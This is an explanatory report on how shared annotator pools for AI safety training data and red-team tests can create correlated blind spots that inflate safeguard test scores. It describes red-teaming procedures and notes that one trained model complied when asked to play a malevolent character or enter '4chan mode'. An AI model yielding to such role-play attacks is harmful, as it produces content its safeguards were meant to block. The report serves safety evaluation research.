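# Overlapping Annotator Workforces and Correlated Blind Spots in AI Safety Training and Test Data

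## Who writes the data that trains and tests AI safeguards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This first stage does not teach a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, so developers add safeguards, which are trained components meant to stop harmful output. People produce much of the data used to train and test these safeguards. They write harmful requests, write answers or choose between them, attach labels, and later write more requests to test whether the safeguards work. Few of them are employed by the company whose model they help build, and most find the work through intermediaries.

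If the same people, or people from the same pool, write both the training examples and the test for a safeguard, they may leave the same things out of both. The safeguard can then pass a test that has the same gaps as its training. How serious this is depends first on who the writers are and how often the same people write both, and little is publicly known about either.

### From harmful request to finished safeguard

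In refusal training, the developer collects requests that the chatbot should turn down, pairs each with a refusal or a safe answer, and trains the chatbot on the pairs so that it gives the same sort of answer to requests it has never seen. A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe ones. It learns from examples that annotators, people paid to write or label such material, have already marked. Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a model, by people or by other programs, to find prompts that draw out harmful responses. Developers can test a model by counting how many attacks succeed, or use the attacks as training data, and many do both.

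*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, gives one of the fullest public accounts of the procedure. Each worker opened a chat window, read an instruction to make the assistant behave badly, looked over a short list of sample topics and typed a brief plan of attack. The worker then chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 (none) to 4. Anthropic did not define "harmful" and left that judgement to the workers.

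Each pick yielded a training example consisting of two replies, with one marked as worse. Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, which gives more harmful replies lower scores, and built two safeguards that use the scores. One generated 16 replies to each message and kept the two with the highest scores. The other used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model adjusts by trial and error to earn higher scores. Anthropic tested both safeguards by sending crowdworkers back to the same chat window.

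The work has become more specialised since 2022. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some write prompts, ideal answers or "rubrics" (checklists of what a good answer contains), and others grade answers against the rubrics. Some write "stumpers", requests chosen because the model fails on them. The interviewees mostly supplied professional skills such as law, design and screenwriting, so their accounts are only indirect evidence about safety data, though the same labour market also supplies safety work. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, notes that data workers increasingly test chatbots after release, including for whether they give instructions for violence or self-harm. Contrary Research, an investor's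 research service with an interest in the sector, lists both preference data and red-teaming among the jobs for which AI labs want experts.

### Four degrees of overlap

Workforces overlap most directly when the same person writes for both the training set and the test set. They overlap more loosely when different people write the two sets but a single data vendor (a company that recruits annotators and sells their work) supplies both groups from its own pool. Buying from two vendors does not always prevent overlap, because both can recruit the same people. Even when the groups have no members in common, the same staff may have taught them the job, giving them the same corrections and the same idea of what a good adversarial prompt looks like.

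A vendor can compare account numbers to check whether the same person worked on both training and test data in its own projects. Outsiders cannot do this, and two vendors would have to combine their records to find workers they share. Lists of workers would not show whether different workers had the same trainers.

No developer appears to have published how many of the people who wrote refusal-training data for any leading model also wrote the prompts used to test it. The available evidence is indirect: papers from 2022, when developers still described their workers in some detail; reporting on the vendors that have emerged since; and one careful measurement from a neighbouring field.

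### A few dozen people

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They recruited 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Paying by the task encourages volume, and some workers reused a template (an insulting term for a given group, beginning with a given letter), varying the group and the letter.

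The same group of 324 people supplied both the training data and the test attacks. They made 17,739 attacks on a model with no safety training beyond a prompt, and these supplied the comparisons for the preference model. They made another 11,852 attacks on the two safeguards built on that preference model. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they faced. Because 50 people produced so much of the output, many of them very likely attacked a safeguard that their own choices had helped to train. The preference model, which was based on the group's choices, also provided one of the two main measures by scoring how harmful the replies in each attack were.

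To check the effect of the skew, the team reran the analysis with statistical controls for unusually prolific and unusually effective workers, and the main results held. Those results compare kinds of model with one another, though, and an attack that nobody in the pool thinks of is missing from the data for every model. Anthropic staff found such attacks when they tried the models informally. The model trained by reinforcement learning complied when asked to play a malevolent character or to enter "4chan mode", named after the notoriously offensive web forum. The workers' data contained no attacks of this type and no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming.

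A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), reports that an even smaller group, roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers, accounted for about 80% of the helpful and harmful conversations Anthropic collected. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations, judged them for sophistication and variety, and put the best workers on a "select" list that they kept on for the rest of the project. The concentration was therefore partly deliberate, which is sensible if the aim is good writing.

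Bai and colleagues put 95% of their data into training and 5% into testing. Twenty people wrote four-fifths of the data, so unless the split sorted by writer, nearly all of them would appear in both parts, and the test could contain new conversations from the same people. In another experiment, the team divided the data in half and trained a preference model on each half, using one to reward the chatbot in training and the other as an independent check. Past about 150,000 training samples, the two began to disagree, with the first giving higher scores. This check can help detect a chatbot that has learned to please one particular preference model, but it is less useful for finding what the crowdworkers left out, because the same crowd produced both halves. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models, and Bai and colleagues remark that changed expectations may have affected the results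 because their workers had lately been talking mostly to better models, which makes sense only if many of the judges were already on the project.

OpenAI worked in a similar way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The same team wrote example answers, ranked outputs to train the reward model (OpenAI's name for a preference model) and did the main evaluations. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

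OpenAI split the prompts, many of which came from its customers, by user account, so that no customer had prompts in both the training set and the test set. But the same people judged answers for both sets. As a check, the researchers hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This avoided using the same individuals, but the new labellers came from the same vendors, so both groups were drawn from the same pool. The second group did not take the screening test that the first had passed.

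### Many vendors, few buyers, the same workers

Annotation projects are no longer limited to 20 or 40 people. Mercor, one of the largest of the new vendors, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. A bigger workforce could supply separate groups to write training and test data, but whether it does depends on which customers each vendor serves.

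Large AI companies share many of their data suppliers. From public sources, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon apparently uses 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. That makes 48 supplier relationships among 30 firms, so at least nine firms must serve more than one of the three companies. Tech Policy Press reported in *Data work is too secretive* that Appen, an older vendor, works for every company in the study except Google, which dropped it in 2024. SOMO's study did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but Dzieza reports that both have been clients of Mercor, and that about half a dozen AI companies buy this kind of data in bulk. By contrast, Silva cites a business database that lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

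Developers sometimes leave a vendor to protect themselves from a rival. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta. No developer is publicly known to have similarly separated the vendors that supply its training data from those that supply its tests.

Workers move between vendors because the work is irregular. A lab orders a batch of data, pauses to see how it affects the model, then changes or cancels the order. Dzieza found that Mercor's contractors sign up with Handshake, Micro1, Alignerr and other competitors while they wait for the next project. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026) that she took 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. An extract in Longreads describes her being hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between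 February and April 2026 alone.

Nobody seems to know how typical she is. Surveys of annotators exist, but there appears to be no published figure for the share who work on more than one platform. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI commissioned, says that relatively little is known about the people who do this work. Its headline figure of 200,000 US "earning opportunities" in 2024 may not represent 200,000 different people.

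### An estimate from Mechanical Turk

Psychologists met the same problem a decade earlier. Hundreds of laboratories were running experiments on Mechanical Turk, each assuming that its participants were fresh, and Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers. In *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated how many people a laboratory could reach, using a method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations.

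The method is called capture-recapture. Catch some fish, tag them and put them back. Catch a second batch later and see what fraction carries a tag. If both catches are random, that fraction estimates the tagged share of the whole pond. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the population is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Researchers estimated the number of Mechanical Turk workers with a method also used to count fish. If five fish in a pond are tagged and a later catch of four includes one of them, the pond holds about 20 fish. For workers, the tag was the permanent identification number that Mechanical Turk attaches to each account. Seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia pooled their records for January 2012 to March 2015, which covered 33,408 people and 114,460 completed sessions. The researchers used a version of the model that allows for people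 joining and leaving.

An average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months, and all seven laboratories together could reach about 11,800. In the records, 36% of workers had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory. Higher pay did not enlarge the pool, but larger batches of tasks did, probably because a small group of very active workers takes the small batches first.

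The paper also covers two studies that separate teams ran at the same time from separate accounts, which is close to the case that matters for safeguards. One study drew 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, and 1,839 people did both. So 61% of the participants in the smaller study were also in the larger one, although the studies differed in topic and pay. The formula gives an estimate of about 16,300 people for the population the studies drew from.

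The 61% figure should not be applied directly to red-teaming. By the same formula, two random groups of n₁ and n₂ people drawn from a pool of N will share about n₁ × n₂ / N people. Two teams of 324 from a pool of 7,300 would have about 14 members in common, or 4%, and two teams of 50 would most likely have none. Since chance alone produces little overlap between small teams, overlap comes mainly from selection. Bai and colleagues admitted only US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, a much smaller pool, and then invited the best back. If two projects choose writers by the same signs of quality, or if the keenest workers look out for this kind of task, the workers they share will tend to be prolific, and a handful of them can account for a large part of both data sets.

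Turnover reduces this overlap. Stewart and colleagues estimated that 26% of workers leave the pool each quarter, so half leave within about seven months and only about 30% remain after a year. At that rate, a developer who waits a year before commissioning a test would recruit mostly new workers.

These numbers describe short psychology experiments with a median pay of 35 cents, whereas vendors in 2026 interview recruits, check their backgrounds and sign contracts with them. Turnover and pool size could be quite different now. The advertised workforce is probably still larger than the pool a project can use. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, but that number is as poor a guide to who will write a given set of prompts as Amazon's 500,000 was.

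### Different people, same trainers

Most evidence on shared instruction comes from reporting on other subjects. In 2022 the developers' own researchers did much of the teaching. Ouyang and colleagues ran an onboarding process, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic corresponded with its select workers over Slack. Anyone who joined such a project late would have picked up the habits of those already there.

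At the large vendors, workers change faster than projects do. Dzieza describes contractors who join hundreds of others on projects already under way, and managers who replace slow workers with new recruits. A communications specialist told bianet, a Turkish news site, that the workforce on a project tripled soon after she or he joined. In both cases, different people write under the same supervisors.

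It is less clear how much this teaching shapes what workers write, because there may not be much of it. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity, in which 87% said they regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for. With little training, workers might rely on their own ideas and write more varied prompts, or they might copy the few sample prompts they have.

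### What the workers know

Asking workers would not reliably show whether they have written both training and test data. Managers at Mercor refer to the customer only as "the client", and each project has a codename. Workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One agreement that Dzieza quotes allows them to say only that they improve models "for a top AI lab".

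One of Dzieza's interviewees, identified by the pseudonym Katya, worked on three Mercor projects in succession. In the first, she wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. In the second, she evaluated conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users. The third was nearly identical to the first, except that she also had to make the model fail. Managers had not told her whose AI she was training or what the first project was for. She may have helped to train, then grade, then attack the same model, or she may equally have worked for three different companies.

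The developers are hardly more open. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used, according to Silva. Yet counting the annotators who work on both training and test data would not be hard. Seven psychology laboratories made a similar count using the identification numbers in their ordinary records. A vendor that has interviewed its contractors on camera and pays them every week knows far more about their identities. It could compare the names on a client's training project with those on its test without showing either list to anyone outside. If the two projects used different vendors, someone would have to match people across companies that compete for the same contracts.

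## What a correlated blind spot is and why a test can miss it

A list of shared workers would show how much two workforces overlap, but not whether the overlap had done any harm. The harm here is a correlated blind spot, a kind of harmful request that is missing from both the training and test data for the same reason, and that the safeguard fails to handle without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's crowdworkers never tried malevolent-character requests in 2022, which is close to a textbook example of a correlated blind spot. They probably skipped these requests for a shared reason, such as the sample topics on the screen or how they were paid, but nobody seems to have asked them.

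The definition refers to a kind of request because every data set lacks almost every possible wording. A safeguard that has learned from fifty requests for poison recipes will probably refuse another one that is worded differently. How broad a "kind" is depends on the safeguard. If it treats a request written as a poem the same way as that request in prose, the poem is not a separate kind.

### Problems that look similar

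Leakage happens when test items, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so the safeguard scores well on questions it was trained on. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI that acts in physical settings, describes a typical precaution. Its creators built the 40,016 training records and the test separately, with no shared samples, annotations, source videos or scenario scripts. This rules out copying but would not rule out a blind spot, because the same people can write two data sets that share no items. Software can search for material that appears in both sets, but that search can't reveal what is missing from both.

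Label noise means that some items carry the wrong label, and annotator disagreement means that people differ over the right one. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators reviewed 76 responses that an automated judge had marked unsafe and relabelled 11.33% of them as safe. They disagreed with only 1.67% of its "safe" labels. Some disagreements are about what safety includes. For example, *Just a strange pic* (2025) analyses comments by annotators who let the quality of an AI-generated image affect how harmful they thought it was. The same annotators could also make the same labelling mistake in both training and test data, which would inflate the score much as a blind spot does. A second group can find that mistake by relabelling a sample, but relabelling can't reveal requests that are missing from the data because nobody wrote them.

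A gap in only the training data or only the test is less dangerous. If the training data lacks a kind of request that the test includes, the safeguard fails the test and the developer finds out. If only the test lacks it, the safeguard has had a chance to learn the right behaviour, although the score doesn't show whether it did.

### The argument and what would defeat it

The case for worrying about overlapping workforces has five premises:

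1. The people who write a safeguard's training data also write its test, or the two groups come from the same pool and learned the job in the same way.
2. People with shared origins write in similar ways and leave out similar things.
3. How well a safeguard handles a request depends on whether it saw similar requests in training.
4. The test lacks the same kinds of request as the training data.
5. Real users send requests of the missing kinds.

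If all five hold, the safeguard fails more often in use than on the test, so the score overstates its safety. Any of the five can be false for a given safeguard.

A developer could disprove the overlap by showing that different people, vendors and trainers produced the two sets. Shared origins would not lead to shared omissions if omissions were mostly personal, so that a large group filled in one another's gaps, or if good instructions overrode people's habits. *STAR* (2024), a method for directing red-teamers with detailed instructions, offers evidence on both. Its instructions targeted gender stereotypes and racial bias, and those became the most common topics. Anthropic and the organisers of an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference gave looser instructions. Their red-teamers converged on topics the instructions had not singled out, namely malicious use and narrow failures such as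 the release of personal information. People given loose instructions seem to cluster on the same topics, but a project can use detailed instructions to change which topics they cover.

The premise about training would be false if safeguards generalised well beyond their training examples. The underlying language model was trained on text about far more kinds of harm than any annotator will write down, and a little refusal training may be enough to make it apply what it learned. Studies that test models on unfamiliar writers, or safeguards on prompts from unfamiliar sources, find that performance drops, but the size of the drop varies widely.

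A test misses the same things as the training data largely because the two share origins, but a developer can prevent this by changing where the test comes from. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for grading. Models trained on scores from GPT-5 mini received their test scores from Qwen 3 32B, and vice versa, so that a model gained nothing by learning one grader's quirks. However, the 72 test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, by a random split. Two graders are also not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

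The premise that real users send the missing requests is the hardest for an outsider to check. If those requests are very rare and do little damage, the blind spot matters little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean test result by itself puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. If every failure falls within one group of requests, a test that almost never samples from that group could come back clean even when users send little else. To conclude anything about use, a developer has to assume some connection between the test prompts and what people will ask.

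Kaur also compared two public collections of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The attack prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the users' queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most users are not attacking anything and a good attack test should look different from ordinary chat. The right comparison would be with a large sample of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

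### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of familiar requests, meaning the kinds in its training data, and on 60% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that 15% of the harmful requests real users send are unfamiliar. These numbers are invented, but they make the mechanism easy to follow. The failure rate in use is

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 60% = 1.7% + 9% = 10.7%.

A test that contains only familiar requests gives a failure rate of about 2%. The safeguard's actual failure rate is more than five times as high, and 84% of its failures come from requests that the test doesn't include.

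A bigger test of the same sort gives the developer a more precise estimate of the failure rate on familiar requests, but no more information about the others. With 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% margin of error around a 2% failure rate is about 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 prompts, it is about 0.09 points.

Changing one number at a time shows which premises matter most:

| Change to the example | Failure rate in use | Test result |
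|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.7% | 2% |
| Safeguard fails on 5% of unfamiliar requests, not 60% | 2.45% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar requests are 1% of real harmful requests, not 15% | 2.58% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar requests make up 3% of the test | 10.7% | 3.74% |
| Retraining halves failures on familiar requests | 9.85% | 1% |

The problem almost disappears if the model generalises well or the blind spot is rare. Retraining is more worrying, because a developer who fixes the failures the test finds will see the score improve by half while the failure rate in use falls by only about 8%.

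Adding a few unfamiliar prompts barely changes the overall score, but it could change what the developer learns. In a test of 1,000 prompts, 30 would be unfamiliar, and about 18 of those would succeed as attacks, compared with about 19 of the other 970. Someone who read each successful attack would find that nearly half were of the same unusual kind, which the percentage alone would not show.

### When more prompts add little

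A test can also be imprecise without being biased, and here too the number of writers matters. Ten prompts from one person tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a trick or a turn of phrase, so they carry less information than ten prompts from ten people. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to red-teaming:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. The number of prompts divided by the design effect is the effective number, roughly how many independent prompts would be equally informative. Kaur clusters prompts that share a template or are paraphrases of one another, but the formula works equally well for prompts by the same writer.

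If 10 writers produce 100 prompts each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the effective number of prompts is about 92 rather than 1,000. Another 1,000 prompts from the same writers would raise the effective number only to about 96, and it can never exceed 100 however many they write. If 100 writers produce ten prompts each instead, the effective number is about 526. The formula is an approximation, and r is assumed here because developers almost never report it. If r were also 0.1 among the 50 most prolific workers in Anthropic's 2022 project, their roughly 31,000 attacks would be equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

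Recruiting more writers makes the measured failure rate more precise, but it does not correct a blind spot they all share. In the worked example, a thousand people with the same blind spot would put the failure rate very close to 2%. Ten people who between them covered everything users ask would give a rough estimate centred on the true rate of 10.7%. The same limit applies when a safeguard passes every item on a test. By Kaur's calculation, no failures in 520 independent prompts means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That bound applies only to the kinds of requests the test samples, and the failure rate on what users send may be quite different.

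### How often two data sets omit the same request

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of shared omissions in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why they usually won't, even if the teams never speak to one another.

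Their model gives each input x a number θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ(x) varies. Choose two programmers at random, and the chance that both fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the program will meet, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. If the versions failed independently, the answer would be E[θ]² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The reasoning behind this is simple. When one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

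Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Their version of the model carries over to safeguards. Choose x at random from the harmful requests that real users send. Let a(x) be the chance that the training data omits requests like x, and b(x) the chance that the test data omits them. The chance that both omit x is

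E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the two processes tend to omit the same requests and negative if each tends to include what the other omits.

Suppose a fifth of requests are difficult for each process, which omits each of those with probability 0.9 and each of the rest with probability 0.1. Each data set then omits 26% of requests. If the same fifth is difficult for both processes, 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 17% of requests are missing from both data sets. If the omissions are unrelated, 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8% are missing from both. If the two difficult fifths do not overlap, 4.2% are. The share missing from both can therefore vary fourfold even when each data set's own coverage stays the same.

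The formula assumes that, for any given request, whether one data set omits it doesn't affect whether the other does. That is reasonable if two different groups write the data sets. If the same people write both, the formula underestimates joint omission, because a person who didn't think of something in March may well not think of it in June. In the extreme case, they omit exactly the same requests both times, and the joint omission is the full 26%. Replacing them with different people who find the same things difficult would lower it to 17%. Lowering it further would require people who find different things difficult.

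A second group with different blind spots may not help if it is careless. Suppose the test writers' difficult fifth does not overlap with the training writers', but the test writers omit 70% of everything else. The joint omission is then 18.6%, which is higher than if the second group were just like the first. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly warn that a pair of programs written by different methods can be less reliable than a pair written by the better method.

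*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses the closest software parallel to training and then testing a safeguard, in which one program goes through two rounds of fault-finding. If both rounds use the same procedure, the second finds fewer of the remaining faults than independence would predict, because the first has already found the easy ones. If the procedures differ, the two rounds together can find more faults than independence would predict, and the paper describes this as more plausible for fault-finding than for writing whole programs. The paper also notes that a procedure may find many faults but improve reliability little, because users rarely encounter those faults. Similarly, a test may cover many kinds of rare request and miss a common one.

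In this model, 17% is a ceiling on the blind spots, not a forecast, because a safeguard may handle a request that nobody included. Also, a(x) and b(x) are hard to measure. The 2001 review makes the same point about θ(x), since estimating it for one input would take a large number of independently written programs. For a safeguard, it would take a large number of independently collected data sets.

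### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clarify, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own 200 random test cases, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested 28th program.

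The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the faults. All the common faults they had analysed turned up at both universities, some 3,000 miles apart, so students did not need to know one another to make the same mistakes.

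Supporters of N-version programming objected, among them Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their complaints at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the entry test too small and the problem too simple to allow much variety. In the critics' own experiment with six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

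Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, whereas the question was how often programs failed on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence, and pointed out that its 64-page specification prescribed much of the design, which would reduce variety. Their strongest point was that a NASA-led replication with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, also found that failures were not independent. In 2005, however, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still described the correlation of faults as debatable.

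The finding against independence looks solid, but separate writing is still useful. According to the 2001 review, when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were worse than some individual programs. By analogy, a separate group of test writers should catch a good deal that the training writers missed, but less than if the groups were independent.

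In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson argue that if programmers are prone to a certain mistake, the people who write the test cases are probably prone to it too. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. The analogy between programming and red-teaming is loose, though. Knight and Leveson's students were solving a geometry problem with right answers and a limited number of ways to go wrong. Writing harmful requests is a much more open task, and the writers might vary more than programmers do, or they might fall back on the same few ideas.

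### Two red teams that agree

Two red teams may report much the same failures and still miss many others. A developer who applies the capture-recapture formula, which researchers use to estimate populations of fish and Mechanical Turk workers, to the overlap between the teams' reports can therefore badly underestimate how many failures remain.

Suppose a safeguard has 100 types of failure, and both teams can find only the same 60 because of how they learned the job. Each team finds 30, and 15 of these coincide, so the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 types. Together the teams have found 45, so the developer believes that 15 remain, when 55 do. The 40 types that neither team can find don't affect any number in the formula.

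The formula assumes that every type is equally easy to find, so it can underestimate the total even when no type is impossible to find. If each team had a 50% chance of finding each of 60 types and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 40, it would find about 32 on average, with about 15 in common, and the estimate would be 68 instead of 100. The formula can also overestimate the total. Two teams that divide the topics between them might each find 30 types but share only five, giving an estimate of 180.

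Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested this method on real software requirements documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, comparing its estimates of the number of defects with the actual number. The estimates tended to be too low and were particularly inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates and attribute them to assumptions that inspections do not fully meet. Briand and colleagues recommend a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. That version should help with failures that are hard to find, but no calculation from the two teams' results will reveal a failure that neither team can find.

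### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose different people write the training data and the test, but both groups follow the same guide, which does not mention requests spread over several messages. If neither group writes such requests and the safeguard fails on them, the shared guide has caused a correlated blind spot. Comparing workers' names would not reveal the problem, because no one belongs to both groups.

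Suppose the same people write both the training and test sets but follow different guides. For training they write direct requests about weapons and self-harm, and for the test they are instructed to use role-play and long conversations. The test may well expose what the training lacked, even though the two workforces overlap completely. *STAR* suggests that instructions can change people's choice of topics this much. Blind spots could remain wherever neither guide gives directions and the writers rely on their own habits.

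Two unrelated groups might also omit the same request by coincidence. In the example of unrelated omissions, this happens to 6.8% of requests. The score is as misleading as it would be with a shared cause, but the definition excludes these cases because the remedy is different. A third unrelated group would include about three-quarters of the requests that the first two missed. If all three groups had the same training, the third would include far fewer of the requests that the first two missed.

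The last case is a writer who has studied the training data, and may have written some of it, and who deliberately writes test requests that it lacks. Her test is more likely to include a request because the training data omits it, so the covariance is negative. Knowing the training data helps her find its gaps better than a stranger could, but only the gaps she can recognise. If she and the other writers have all failed to imagine some kind of request, reading the training data will not necessarily bring it to mind.

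## Whether models learn the habits of individual writers

A safeguard can score higher when the same people write its training and test data, even if neither set leaves anything out. People repeat themselves, so a model trained on hundreds of one person's examples may do better on that person's next example than on a stranger's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared separate batches of reviews by the same people and found that they reused favourite phrases fairly consistently. Most studies of whether models learn such habits cover tasks outside safety and use data sets that record who wrote each example.

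### Three data sets and a small model

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran the standard experiment in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They were worried about the common practice of picking a few good workers to write thousands of examples for a data set. They chose three data sets whose creators had kept the writers' identification codes.

| Data set | Examples | Writers | Share by the five most prolific writers |
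|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% |

For OpenBookQA, each worker received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, workers wrote questions linking two everyday concepts. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to identify which. Geva and colleagues took BERT-base, a small language model then close to the best available, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each data set.

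They first put a code identifying the writer in front of each example. The code could help the model only if the writer's identity was related to the right answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two probably aren't. The experiment doesn't show what the model learned from the codes. It may have learned, for example, that one writer tends to make the right answer the longest, or that another puts "not" into most contradictions.

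In practice a model isn't given the writer's identifier, so a writer's habits matter only if the model can detect them in the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to name the writer, choosing between the five most prolific people in each data set and "other". They measured its performance by F1, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. The maximum is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five writers, and 0.8 for a person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA's questions. It scored below 0.5 for MNLI's writers, so although knowing the writer helped on MNLI too, BERT could not easily identify the writer from the sentences.

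### Strangers' questions

The last experiment comes closest to the problem with safeguards. Geva and colleagues trained BERT without any examples by certain writers, then measured its accuracy on those writers' examples. They compared this with its accuracy on a random split of the same size, in which the same writers can appear in both the training and test sets.

For each data set they tried five groups of five occasional writers. In OpenBookQA, accuracy for every group was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split. The change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5 in CommonsenseQA, and from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 2.5 in MNLI. They also set aside each data set's five most prolific writers one at a time, and accuracy fell in seven of those 15 cases and rose in eight.

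The OpenBookQA result is striking but imprecise, because the five groups had written only about 45 to 130 questions each and the difference varied a good deal between repeated runs. The comparison is also flawed because a random sample of OpenBookQA consists mainly of questions by prolific writers. If occasional writers write harder questions, the model will be less accurate on those questions whether or not its training data included others by the same writers.

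### Hard examples or unfamiliar writers

Geva and colleagues tested whether the model did badly on the missing writer's examples because her questions were hard or because it hadn't learned her habits. They moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of her examples into the training data, each time removing the same number of other people's examples to keep the training set the same size. A few of her examples should help a lot if the model hadn't learned her habits, but not much if her questions were just hard.

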